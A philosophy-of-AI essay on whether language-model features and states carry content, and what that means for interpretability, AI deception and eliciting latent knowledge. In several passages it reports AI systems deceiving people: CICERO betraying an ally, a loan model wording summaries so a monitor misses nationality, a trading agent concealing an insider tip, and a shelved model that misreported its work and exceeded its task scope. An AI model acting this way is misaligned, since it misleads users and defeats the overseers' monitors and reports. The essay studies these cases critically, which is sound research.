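Other researchers have dropped the misrepresentation condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adopts close counterparts of the other two conditions and calls this one redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, so the test needn't require that misrepresentation be possible. The premise seems right, since an ant's home vector explains the ant's run only together with how the ant uses the vector. However,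 Ramsey's firing pin carries information about the trigger, and the gun uses that information. Without the misrepresentation condition, something else has to explain why the pin isn't a representation.

Harding's condition may not exclude the pin either, because its standard of error comes from the task. Researchers specify the task as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is, and they could do the same for a gun. Harding deliberately makes the account relative to a task to avoid deciding whether a model's states have meaning independently of human interpretation. Egan could therefore accept all three tests and still regard the resulting contents as a gloss.

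### Are features stable?

If a feature is a real component of a network, we might expect different autoencoders to find it. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on a small language model three times, changing only the random numbers they started with. They called a feature stable if both other autoencoders had a feature pointing in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, but no pair met the standard when the researchers randomly rotated one set of directions.

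The results depended heavily on *k*, the number of features the autoencoder could use at once. About 64% of features were stable when *k* was 64, 56% when it was 128, and 3% when it was 256. Most features hardly ever fired when *k* was 256, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable. Lim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which two autoencoders for a larger model, Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features.

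Lim and colleagues matched the stable features across three autoencoders and found that matched features usually fired on the same words, with a median correlation of 0.90 for the two smaller values of *k*. These features therefore seem to reflect something about the network. But the autoencoders were trained on the same data in the same order, which probably increased the correlation.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition. Biologists study both whole organisms and the cells inside them, and neither level is the only real one. Similarly, one autoencoder may split a feature that another leaves whole, and each description may suit a different purpose. This is a good answer to worries about how finely to divide a network, but it helps less when two autoencoders find different features because they had different random starting points. Their descriptions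 aren't at different levels, and nobody chose between them for a purpose. A realist about vehicles, such as Egan, shouldn't assume that a direction is a vehicle just because one autoencoder found it.

Even a stable feature can have a misleading label. Researchers usually choose the label by looking at texts that activate the feature, which doesn't show them the relevant texts that fail to activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new texts similar to those that activated each feature, and measured how many of the new texts also activated it.

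Most features responded to most of the new texts, but of the 1,347 that had scored highly for interpretability, 82 responded to at most half and 23 to at most a fifth. Flaws in the new texts don't seem to explain this, since human judges considered 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. The 82 features are only about 6% of the total, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded most of the features they sampled, which may have favoured simpler ones. They also found that autoencoders with more features did worse on average.

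If a feature labelled "harmful request" doesn't activate when someone makes a harmful request, researchers would need other evidence to conclude that the model failed to detect the harm. The feature belongs to an autoencoder, which isn't part of the model, and another of the autoencoder's features may have activated instead. For example, a feature for mathematics may stay inactive because a more specific feature for algebra has activated.

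A label can also describe a feature's effect on the output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated from a model's weights which tokens (words or parts of words) each feature should make more likely. One feature promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". To test these predictions, they set a feature to zero on a text that strongly activated it and measured how much the predicted token's score changed. The change was larger than for a matched control feature in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

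A feature's effect on the model's output is much better evidence of what the feature does than a list of texts that activate it. But this evidence is available for only some features. In two of the models, only about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of tokens by Liu and Deng's standards. The effect also doesn't settle what the feature represents. A feature that makes the word "ice" more likely might represent ice, or it might be closer to what Ward calls a trigger.

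Another possible source of evidence is similarity between whole models. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that large models converge on similar representations because they all approximate the same reality. They relied on measurements showing that as models become more capable, the similarities between inputs in one model increasingly match those in another. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that such measurements can't solve the disjunction problem, because even a perfect match between two models leaves open what their shared states represent.

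Models trained on similar text may also agree because they learned the same errors from it. Some of the agreement may be accidental. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models have more opportunities to agree by chance. When the researchers corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence disappeared, although the models still tended to agree about which inputs were closest to one another.

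### Words a model is ready to say

Some of the best recent evidence that models use particular directions comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the AI company Anthropic released in July 2026 along with a summary, *A global workspace in language models*. Anthropic's researchers wanted to find the concepts that its language model, Claude, was ready to put into words, whether or not it went on to do so. For each layer ℓ of the network, they calculated:

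*J*_ℓ = E[ ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t ]

Here *h*_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position *t* in a text, and *h*_final,t′ is the activation in the final layer at the same or a later position. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first affects the second, and E averages this over many positions and a thousand texts. The model already has a matrix that turns final activations into a score for each token. Multiplying that matrix by *J*_ℓ gives a direction for each token, such as "spider". Moving an activation along this direction tends to make the model more likely to say "spider", at that position or a later one. The method is called the Jacobian lens.

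The researchers used the lens on the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, similar swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in two versions of Claude and 54% of the time in a smaller one.

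The researchers tested whether the "spider" direction just contains a little of the direction for "8" by comparing swaps of the unspoken concepts with swaps of the answers. Swapping the concepts took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to identify the animal and then use it to work out the number of legs.

They also built probes for the unspoken concepts without using the lens. They split each probe's direction into a part that the lens could express and a remainder, which contained most of the variance. Swapping the lens part changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they stopped the remainder from affecting the lens directions, swapping it produced the expected answer in only 6% of cases. Much of what a probe detects may therefore play little part in a given piece of reasoning.

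These results support more than the thin sense of "representation". The model forms a state that corresponds to something absent from its input and uses that state to reach an answer, which is a large part of what the thick sense requires. But the experiments don't show that the "spider" state has an accuracy condition of its own, or establish what would make it inaccurate.

### Three readings of "Spanish"

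The direction for "Spanish" is a useful test case because the researchers both read it and changed it. They gave Claude a short passage in Spanish and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The lens showed "Spanish" in all four kinds of task.

The researchers then swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" across the words of the question. Claude answered that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when the researchers had inserted a French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

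The claim "this direction represents Spanish" could mean any of the following:

- Covariance: the direction tends to be active when the passage is in Spanish.
- Causal role: the direction's activity affects how the model answers questions that depend on the passage's language.
- Content: the direction's activity is accurate if the passage is in Spanish, and inaccurate otherwise.

The covariance claim holds in all four tasks, while the causal claim holds only in the first two. This supports Harding's decision to assess representations relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. In this case, though, a more general claim would be misleading, because the model doesn't seem to use the direction when it continues the passage.

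Ramsey could accept the covariance and causal claims but suspect that the direction is only a relay. The passage activates the direction, which then affects the answer. Affecting several kinds of answer would not make it more than a relay, since a doorbell button could also turn on a light and start a camera.

However, Ramsey also thinks that the inputs and outputs of a subtask can be genuine representations, as when a system multiplies by repeated addition. Similarly, when Claude calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. If one part of the network identifies the passage's language and another uses it to find an author, the "Spanish" state could be a representation of the same kind. To persuade Ramsey, researchers would have to identify these parts and show that the network divides the task this way.

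Hutto and Myin could also accept the first two claims, though they would dislike saying that the network stores or transmits information. Their view of the content claim is less clear, because they think content depends on shared social practices, and a language model learns from the products of those practices. They could say that the answer "French" is false when a person reads it as a claim about the passage, but deny that any state inside the model is false. To attribute content to the model itself, they would need to know whether it takes part in the practice of making claims or only produces text that people use in it.

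Egan would put the covariance and the causal role in the theory proper, and treat "Spanish" as a gloss that connects them with the model's ability to answer questions about the passage. Another theorist might use a different gloss. Although the researchers found the direction through its effect on the word "Spanish", the same swap also changes "Hola" to "Bonjour", which suggests that the language is a better gloss than the word for explaining these answers.

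A realist can accept all three claims, but has to show that the state's function gives it this particular accuracy condition. The obvious source of that function is training, which may have favoured using such states to answer questions about Spanish correctly. But the state could also work like an instruction to answer as though the language were Spanish. The swap would then give the model an unsuitable instruction, and an instruction can be unsuitable without being false. So even if the state has content, the swap may not make the model misrepresent the passage.

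### What each reading allows researchers to infer

| Inference | Covariance | Causal role | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting when the direction will be active | Yes, for inputs like those tested | Not by itself | Only if the state is usually accurate |
| Steering the output | Not by itself | Yes, in tasks like those tested | Only with knowledge of the causal role |
| Saying that the model was mistaken | Its answer was wrong | Its answer was wrong, and the state helped to cause it | The state was wrong too |
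| Expecting the label to hold on new inputs | If the correlation persists | If the model uses the direction in the same way | The content may stay the same even if errors become common |

The covariance and content claims treat mistakes differently because only a representation can be false, as *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) also notes. If a Portuguese passage activates the "Spanish" direction, the covariance claim implies only that the correlation is imperfect, while the content claim implies that the state is wrong about the passage.

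We can still call the answer wrong without attributing content to the state. If someone asks which language a Portuguese passage is in and Claude says "Spanish", we need only the question and the passage to tell that the answer is false. A company that tests its model's answers against a list of correct ones doesn't need a theory of what the model's activations mean.

A claim about what a feature represents also doesn't help researchers much in predicting how it will respond to new inputs. A thermometer represents temperature even in conditions where it is usually wrong. Similarly, a feature might represent harmful requests and yet miss most of those written in slang. To decide whether to rely on it for such requests, researchers need to know how it performs on slang or why it responds to harmful requests.

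The content claim may make a bad label harder to correct. Suppose a feature labelled "harmful request" often responds to harmless questions about chemistry. A researcher who intended only a covariance claim has to revise the label, perhaps to "dangerous substances". Someone who intended a content claim can keep the label and say that the model often misrepresents chemistry questions as harmful. That explanation might be true, but it needs independent support, such as evidence that the model treats these questions as it treats harmful requests.

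### Do error claims need content?

An engineer who finds and fixes faults might conclude that nothing practical depends on content. In Harding's imaginary case of BERT and "waltzes", the engineer finds that the word has produced a state that usually occurs with verbs, and that the later layers have processed it accordingly. She changes the state to one that usually occurs with nouns, and BERT then accepts the sentence. She can describe the fault, predict the effect of the repair and carry it out without saying that BERT misrepresented the word.

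The best reply is that she has to decide which part went wrong. She blames the state because it doesn't match the word, which seems to require a view about which state would have matched. But she can get that view from what the state usually correlates with and how it affects later layers. In this example, both link the state to verbs.

What a state occurs with could also conflict with how later layers use it. For example, a state might nearly always occur with nouns while later layers use it as a sign of a verb. A realist may say that the state correctly represents a noun and the later layers misread it, or that it means *verb* and usually occurs in error. If the state has no content, there is no fact about which description is right. An engineer could still change either the state or the layers that use it. She would choose the repair that worked best on other sentences and did the least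 damage elsewhere, and knowing which part was mistaken wouldn't tell her which repair that was.

The case is harder when nobody can check the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example where the lens shows that Claude has identified a protein's biological function from its sequence. Suppose the lens shows "toxin" for a protein that nobody has studied, and a biologist wants to know whether it is one. A theory of content might specify what would make the model's state wrong, but not how likely that is. She would learn more from the method's record on similar proteins and from evidence about which parts of the sequence the model relied on.

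Most practical uses of feature labels therefore don't seem to require realism about content. Without it, though, researchers can't claim that an inner state is wrong independently of the standard they apply to it. They can still call the state a misrepresentation, as shorthand for saying that it doesn't match the input as it usually does and that it leads to a bad output. Many people will take the word to mean something stronger.

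Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks what the stronger claim would require. Wu distinguishes information and statistical encoding, which neural networks clearly have, from states that are directed at something, can misrepresent, and are used by the system in a way sensitive to their content. On Wu's account, a misrepresentation must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only to an observer.

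Wu doubts that existing theories can explain how a physical system first comes to have states with content. For example, Wu objects that Dretske's learning period presupposes a suitable causal and functional organisation. But a system can have the causal organisation it needs for learning without already having content, so Dretske's account doesn't seem circular. His opponents need to show that what the system learns doesn't amount to content.

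Wu's requirement suggests a further experiment on the "Spanish" direction. Researchers could swap it for "French" in a single layer and leave the rest of the network unchanged. If later layers consistently used the passage to restore "Spanish", the model would be correcting the state to fit the text. This would be better evidence of a standard within the model than a change in its answer after the swap. But a thermostat also corrects the temperature of a room, so a sceptic could still say that the network was only returning to its usual state.

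## Does deception by an AI system require determinate beliefs?

An engineer can fix a model's wrong answer without deciding whether any state inside the model was wrong, but calling the answer deceptive seems to require a claim about what the model believed and wanted. If a colleague tells you that a two o'clock meeting starts at three, she has deceived you only if she didn't believe it and wanted you to believe it. If a language model has no determinate beliefs, it isn't obvious what could distinguish its deceptions from its mistakes.

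### Definitions with and without a mind

On one definition, an AI system can deceive without having beliefs or goals. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. To meet this definition, a system must regularly mislead people because it is optimising for something other than the truth, such as winning a game or pleasing its users.

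Their main example is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany so. Anyone can establish this from the messages and their order.

This definition doesn't require the deceiver to have beliefs, but England's player still has to believe something false. Someone who thinks nobody has beliefs couldn't use it as it stands, though Egan could, because she keeps belief ascriptions.

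The definition is also broad enough to count a chatbot as deceptive for repeating a popular myth about cracking your knuckles, if it does so because it learned to imitate human text. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) has an even broader definition that includes any output that reliably misleads, even when the cause is an inaccurate model of the world, so a sincere mistake counts as deception if the system makes it often enough.

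The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of deception meant to exclude mere mistakes without appealing to intention. The definition requires that the listener's response benefit the system and be reasonable given what the listener believes. But it also requires that the listener's belief differ from the system's own, so it still depends on the system having beliefs.

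Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a more openly mentalistic definition in 2023. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as follows. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T has a false belief about φ.
3. S does not believe φ.

They define belief and intention by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. Roughly, this means the agent would have been content with the other policy if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

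They illustrate this with a game between a signaller, which is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and a target, which wants to attack only a weak signaller. The target sees only whether the signaller defends or retreats. The signaller gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because the target would attack.

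When the signaller is weak, all three conditions hold. The target holds back but would have attacked if it had observed weakness, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. If the target were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points, so it defends to prevent an attack. The signaller doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would have defended whichever type it had observed.

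The signaller has observed that it is weak, but by the same test it doesn't believe this, because its behaviour never depends on its strength. A deceiver in this sense only has to lack the belief it conveys, and needn't believe the truth.

The modeller also chooses which propositions the agents can have beliefs about. Suppose strong signallers are always well supplied and weak ones never are. The target's behaviour then fits the belief that the signaller is well supplied just as well as the belief that it is strong, much as the frog's behaviour fits several contents. But this doesn't affect the verdict about deception, because both beliefs are false when the signaller is weak.

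Since the definitions concern only behaviour, Sahbane and colleagues could write a program that checks every possible situation in two small games and blocks deceptive policies during training. They knew what each agent was trying to achieve because they had written the payoffs themselves, but nobody has a list of payoffs for a language model.

### Stick insects, dogs and loan applications

To test a detector of strategic deception, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples.

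Part of the difficulty is that deception comes in levels, a classification adapted from research on animals. In passive deception, an animal misleads others whatever it does, as a stick insect's body misleads predators. In conditioned deception, an animal responds to a cue, as when an opossum plays dead under threat. Such responses can also be learned. A dog may whine at the door when it doesn't need the toilet, because whining has got it into the garden before. In tactical deception, an agent acts to affect someone else's mind, as a poker player does when she bluffs.

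One can tell which kind the dog is engaged in by watching what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned that whining works.

Smith and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a model that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues trained to assess loan applications. The model summarised each application, and another copy read the summary and made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which influenced the decision without alerting the monitor.

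The model may have planned to hide the applicant's nationality from the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about certain applicants. Smith and colleagues expect the reflex, because the training was so narrow, but think that only further investigation could tell which it was. They recommend changing the circumstances to see whether the behaviour changes. For instance, researchers could tell the model that the monitor is off, or that the reader will receive the applicant's nationality separately. A model that used critical language to get information past the monitor would then have no reason to continue, while a model with a reflex would carry on. Carrying on would be weaker evidence of a reflex than stopping would be of a plan, since such narrow training might also teach a model to ignore new information.

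### Playing a part

Role-play creates a different problem. The MASK benchmark instructs a model to act as a secret service agent guarding classified documents after a security breach. The President then asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but in the style of a novel, describing its rigid posture and steady gaze. MASK would label the answer dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the instructions. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model was writing fiction, and novelists don't deceive their readers by inventing things.

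Some evidence supports this. When asked who would be most likely to write such prompts, Gemini often suggested an AI safety researcher. And when told to stop role-playing and describe themselves, models in these scenarios nearly always dropped the character.

Other prompts seem to change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Asking it to stop role-playing had little effect, and it usually kept calling itself Qwen until they gave it convincing evidence that it wasn't or used prompts resembling jailbreaks. But when they had told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it readily stopped when asked. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief about its identity. If so, its false claim to be Qwen wasn't a lie.

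### The intentional stance

Smith and colleagues use Daniel Dennett's intentional stance to say what a model believes. Someone who takes this stance predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires. On their version, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. For example, a programmer who says that Gemini thinks her project uses one tool, when it uses another, can predict which suggestions Gemini will make and work out how to correct them.

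Some philosophers also require an explicit internal representation of what the system believes. Smith and colleagues think that such a representation might be enough for belief but isn't necessary. They give the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can exploit this habit even if nothing in the program represents discovered attacks and each one results from a separate search. Deception could also be a pattern of this kind. It would then be easier to attribute but harder to detect, since a probe might find no internal state common to all cases.

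This view is realist about belief in one respect, because whether an attribution predicts a model's behaviour is a matter of fact, and the pattern would exist even if nobody looked for it. But the view doesn't imply that any state inside the system has content, and it allows for cases where two attributions predict equally well and neither is the true one. This makes it more deflationary than Egan's account, on which a belief ascription at least picks out an inner cause.

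Several different attributions of beliefs and goals often predict a current language model's behavior equally well. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety and a mate, and infer its beliefs from what it does. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if it wants anything. In a conversation it does little except produce text, so there are few actions to compare with its words. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest that claims about a model's beliefs and goals are at best difficult to establish and at worst underdetermined, meaning that no fact settles them.

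Underdetermination doesn't always matter. In one of their examples, someone arrives at work without her keycard and says that she left it at home. There may be no fact about whether she believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or merely somewhere in the house. If it is in her car, she is wrong on any of these descriptions. With the secret service agent, by contrast, some of the candidate descriptions imply that deception took place and others don't. So deception in the mentalistic sense doesn't require perfectly determinate beliefs, but the beliefs must be determinate enough to rule out a sincere mistake or fiction.

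### Lessons from ape language

An attribution of belief can also seem to predict well because nobody has compared it with a more mundane explanation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) gives the example of attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many researchers thought that apes were acquiring language. Herb Terrace then recorded another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs. Nim's longer sequences were mostly repeated requests for things like oranges, which suggested that he signed until he got what he wanted.

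Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar faults in research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. They criticise this research for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, having unclear theories and freely using words such as "pretend" and "willing". For example, Park and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to exclude bots, by claiming to have a vision disability. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested the website for hiring someone and did the browsing, and that the prompts aren't public.

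They also compare a model to an actor. Someone who plays a gangster convincingly doesn't necessarily want to hurt anyone, and his performance doesn't predict what he will do offstage. This is a good reason not to infer a model's general tendencies from one dramatic scenario. The comparison is less reassuring when a model has access to a real email account, because the people who receive its messages aren't watching a performance.

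Smith and colleagues can accept most of this. By their own criterion, attributing deceptive intent to a system should let us predict something that we couldn't predict from "it follows instructions" or "it makes mistakes."

### From outputs to mechanisms

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes some tests of this kind. It starts with a device that tosses one coin to determine whether it says it will trade on insider information, and another to determine whether it says it will admit this to the user. In a quarter of cases, the device says it will trade and won't admit it. Someone who judged only by the output would call the device deceptive in those cases, although the user's beliefs have no influence on the coins.

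Shkolnikov distinguishes four mistakes that researchers can make about language models:

- Deferred commitment: they treat a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it had already made the choice.
- Selection misattribution: they assume that the model favoured the answer it gave, although software often picks at random among the possible next words, including less probable ones.
- Utility misattribution: they treat a preference for a false answer as a preference for misleading someone.
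- Emergence misattribution: they credit the model with inventing a strategy that came from its prompt or training data.

To test for deferred commitment, Shkolnikov asked two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When later asked what they had chosen, the models spread their answers across the ten options. When the prompt instead told them which option was their secret choice, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. In the first condition the models had made no choice, so a model that named option 3 and then option 7 was not lying about its choice, though it might appear to be.

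Another experiment adapted a scenario that Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that has bought shares after receiving a confidential tip. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it had received non-public information. Shkolnikov measured the preference for concealment as:

*q* = P(conceal) / (P(conceal) + P(admit))

Amy already knew about the tip in some prompts but not in others. With no money at stake, *q* was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when she didn't know.

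This resembles the test with the sceptical dog owner, and the result is evidence against a reflex of denying everything. But the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when "yes" meant admitting the tip, and only 8 and 1 when "no" meant admitting it. The models may also have learned that in human writing, people seldom deny what their listener already knows. These results show that the models' answers can depend on what the listener knows, but not that the models have a stable disposition to mislead.

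Shkolnikov also compared giving Alpha a motive for concealment with telling it how to conceal the tip. The explicit tactic raised *q* by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. He concludes that even good evidence of a deceptive mechanism doesn't show that the objective belongs to the model. Whether the objective is the model's own matters for predicting what it will do under a different prompt, but a supplied objective doesn't make the behaviour less deceptive. A spy who follows orders still deceives, and Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows for a supplied objective.

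### What a release decision needs

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Another reason for shelving it was that it exceeded the scope of its tasks without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes how hard it is to prevent this without making a model give up too easily.

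Testers can check a model's account of its work against a log. If the model says it ran every check and the log shows it skipped two, the account is false and will probably mislead the user. The cause could be a lost record of a long task, a habit of writing confident summaries, or tactical concealment. Users can't rely on the reports in any of these cases, so OpenAI didn't need to know what the model believed in order to withhold it. Nor did it need to show that the false reports served some further outcome, which Park and colleagues' definition of deception requires.

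Deciding whether a retrained model is safe to release also requires knowing what causes its false reports. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to look for the root cause and to reward the correct behaviour in further training. If the false reports come from poor record-keeping, rewarding accurate ones may well fix the problem. If they depend on whether anyone is likely to check, the same training could teach the model to be accurate only when a check is likely. It would then do better in tests but still mislead users elsewhere. Researchers could test for this by varying whether the user has access to the log. Egan could include the result in her theory proper, because it would identify a cause of the false reports without assigning a content to any of the model's states.

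Researchers can therefore measure a model's false reports, withhold the model, and test whether its answers depend on what others know, even if it has no determinate content. Accusing the model of lying is harder to justify, because it can lie only if it believes that what it says is false. Smith and colleagues consider having detectors look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, but find that this raises the same problem, because a model that knows a statement is false also believes it is false. If no fact settles whether Gemini was lying to the President or writing a scene, a detector can't be right or wrong about that transcript, and researchers shouldn't use the transcript to score detectors.

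## Latent knowledge and goals: how much determinacy do they need?

People who ask a model for information often care more about whether its answer is right than about whether it is lying. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is to get a model to report what it knows about things that the people asking can't check. "Latent" here means hidden from them.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu 2021) introduces the problem with an imagined building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's locks and other devices. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes a given series of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

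Some of these actions may be too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan might let a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and leave with the real one, and the predicted video would still look good. But the predictor seems to know about the trick, because it could hardly have predicted the video without taking the trick into account.

The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a part that uses the predictor's inner workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People would train it on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answers. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, the "direct translator", translates what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. The other, the "human simulator", predicts what a person who saw the video would believe. The two disagree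 only when a theft is clever enough to fool people, and those scenes can't be in the training data because nobody could label them correctly. If people mislabel some of the training scenes, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies their mistakes.

Penalising complicated reporters would favour the direct translator only if it were simpler than the human simulator. The direct translator needs only something like a dictionary, but if the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms, say, that dictionary may be longer than the model of human reasoning that the human simulator has to contain.

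A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of scenes that produce the same video, although the diamond is safe in one and missing in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so one could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter that was wrong about the diamond in both scenes would also earn the reward.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the worry into a theorem. They call an answer honest if it is the agent's best guess. If an agent observes *o*, the answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest when, for every other possible answer *y*′:

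P_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P_A(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*)

P_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. If a weather-reporting system gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, and rain and fog 0.2 each, its honest answer is that the sun is shining, but that answer is truthful only if the sun is in fact shining. Similarly, a football referee who wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes may honestly disallow a valid goal.

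Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce an agent that says what its evaluator would believe, even if the evaluator, whether a person or a program, is always right during training. This can happen when the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation and the training method has no preference among agents that perform perfectly in training. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every fully capable agent will say what the evaluator would believe.

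The first result is less pessimistic than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training may go wrong but doesn't estimate how often it will. It also doesn't rule out methods that choose between agents by examining their internals.

### Is there a fact about what the predictor knows?

Christiano and colleagues write that there should be some "correct" reporter. In their simplest example, the predictor has a variable for what is at each position in space, so the reporter can find the diamond just by checking each position. But they worry that a real model may reason in ways that don't correspond neatly to any human concept. Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent's model has the same variables as the world, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. They admit that if a question is about something with no counterpart in the agent's model, it isn't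 obvious what an honest answer would be. Their theorem therefore assumes the determinate content that deflationists doubt.

On Egan's view, "the predictor knows that the diamond is gone" is a gloss. The theory proper would be that some state of the predictor usually occurs when the diamond is missing and affects the predicted video. Most of the practical problem remains, because the owner wants to know whether the diamond is in the vault, and that question has an answer whatever the predictor's states mean. Christiano and colleagues stress that such questions concern plain facts about the world rather than what the AI is trying to do. We can therefore restate the aim as finding a reporter whose answers stay correct when people can no longer judge the scene. Researchers could test reporters by staging thefts that fool the people who label the videos but not the researchers.

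We can also restate much of the difference between an honest mistake and a failure to report. Suppose the reporter says that the diamond is safe when it is gone. If none of the predictor's states distinguished this scene from one with a safe diamond, the predictor missed the theft. If one of them did, and it helped produce the predicted video, the reporter failed to pass something on.

This restatement fails when the predictor's state fits several descriptions. The same state might occur when a thief steals the diamond and when a jeweller takes it away for cleaning. It may then be indeterminate whether the predictor's latent knowledge is that the diamond was stolen or only that it was removed. The owner can still learn that the diamond is gone, but there is no single correct way for a reporter to translate the state into an answer about theft.

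Friedl and colleagues also show that, in suitable environments, the distinction between honesty and truthfulness matters less for very capable agents. If an agent's observations settle the answer and its model of the world is good enough, its best guess is always true, so an honest policy is the same as a truthful one. For weaker agents, or those with too little information, one still needs to know the agent's best guess.

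### Looking for truth in the activations

Some researchers have tried to read a model's best guess from its activations. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without telling it any right answers. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one for each possible answer. The probe gives the two statements probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, and training makes this quantity as small as possible:

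[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is small if the probe assigns one of the statements a probability near zero. The two terms sum to 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. Across six language models and ten datasets, the method was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

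The method seemed to offer a way around the human simulator because no person labels the answers. But in 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that truth isn't the only thing that meets these two conditions, since any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet them perfectly. The probe only has to give 1 and 0 when the question has the property, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't.

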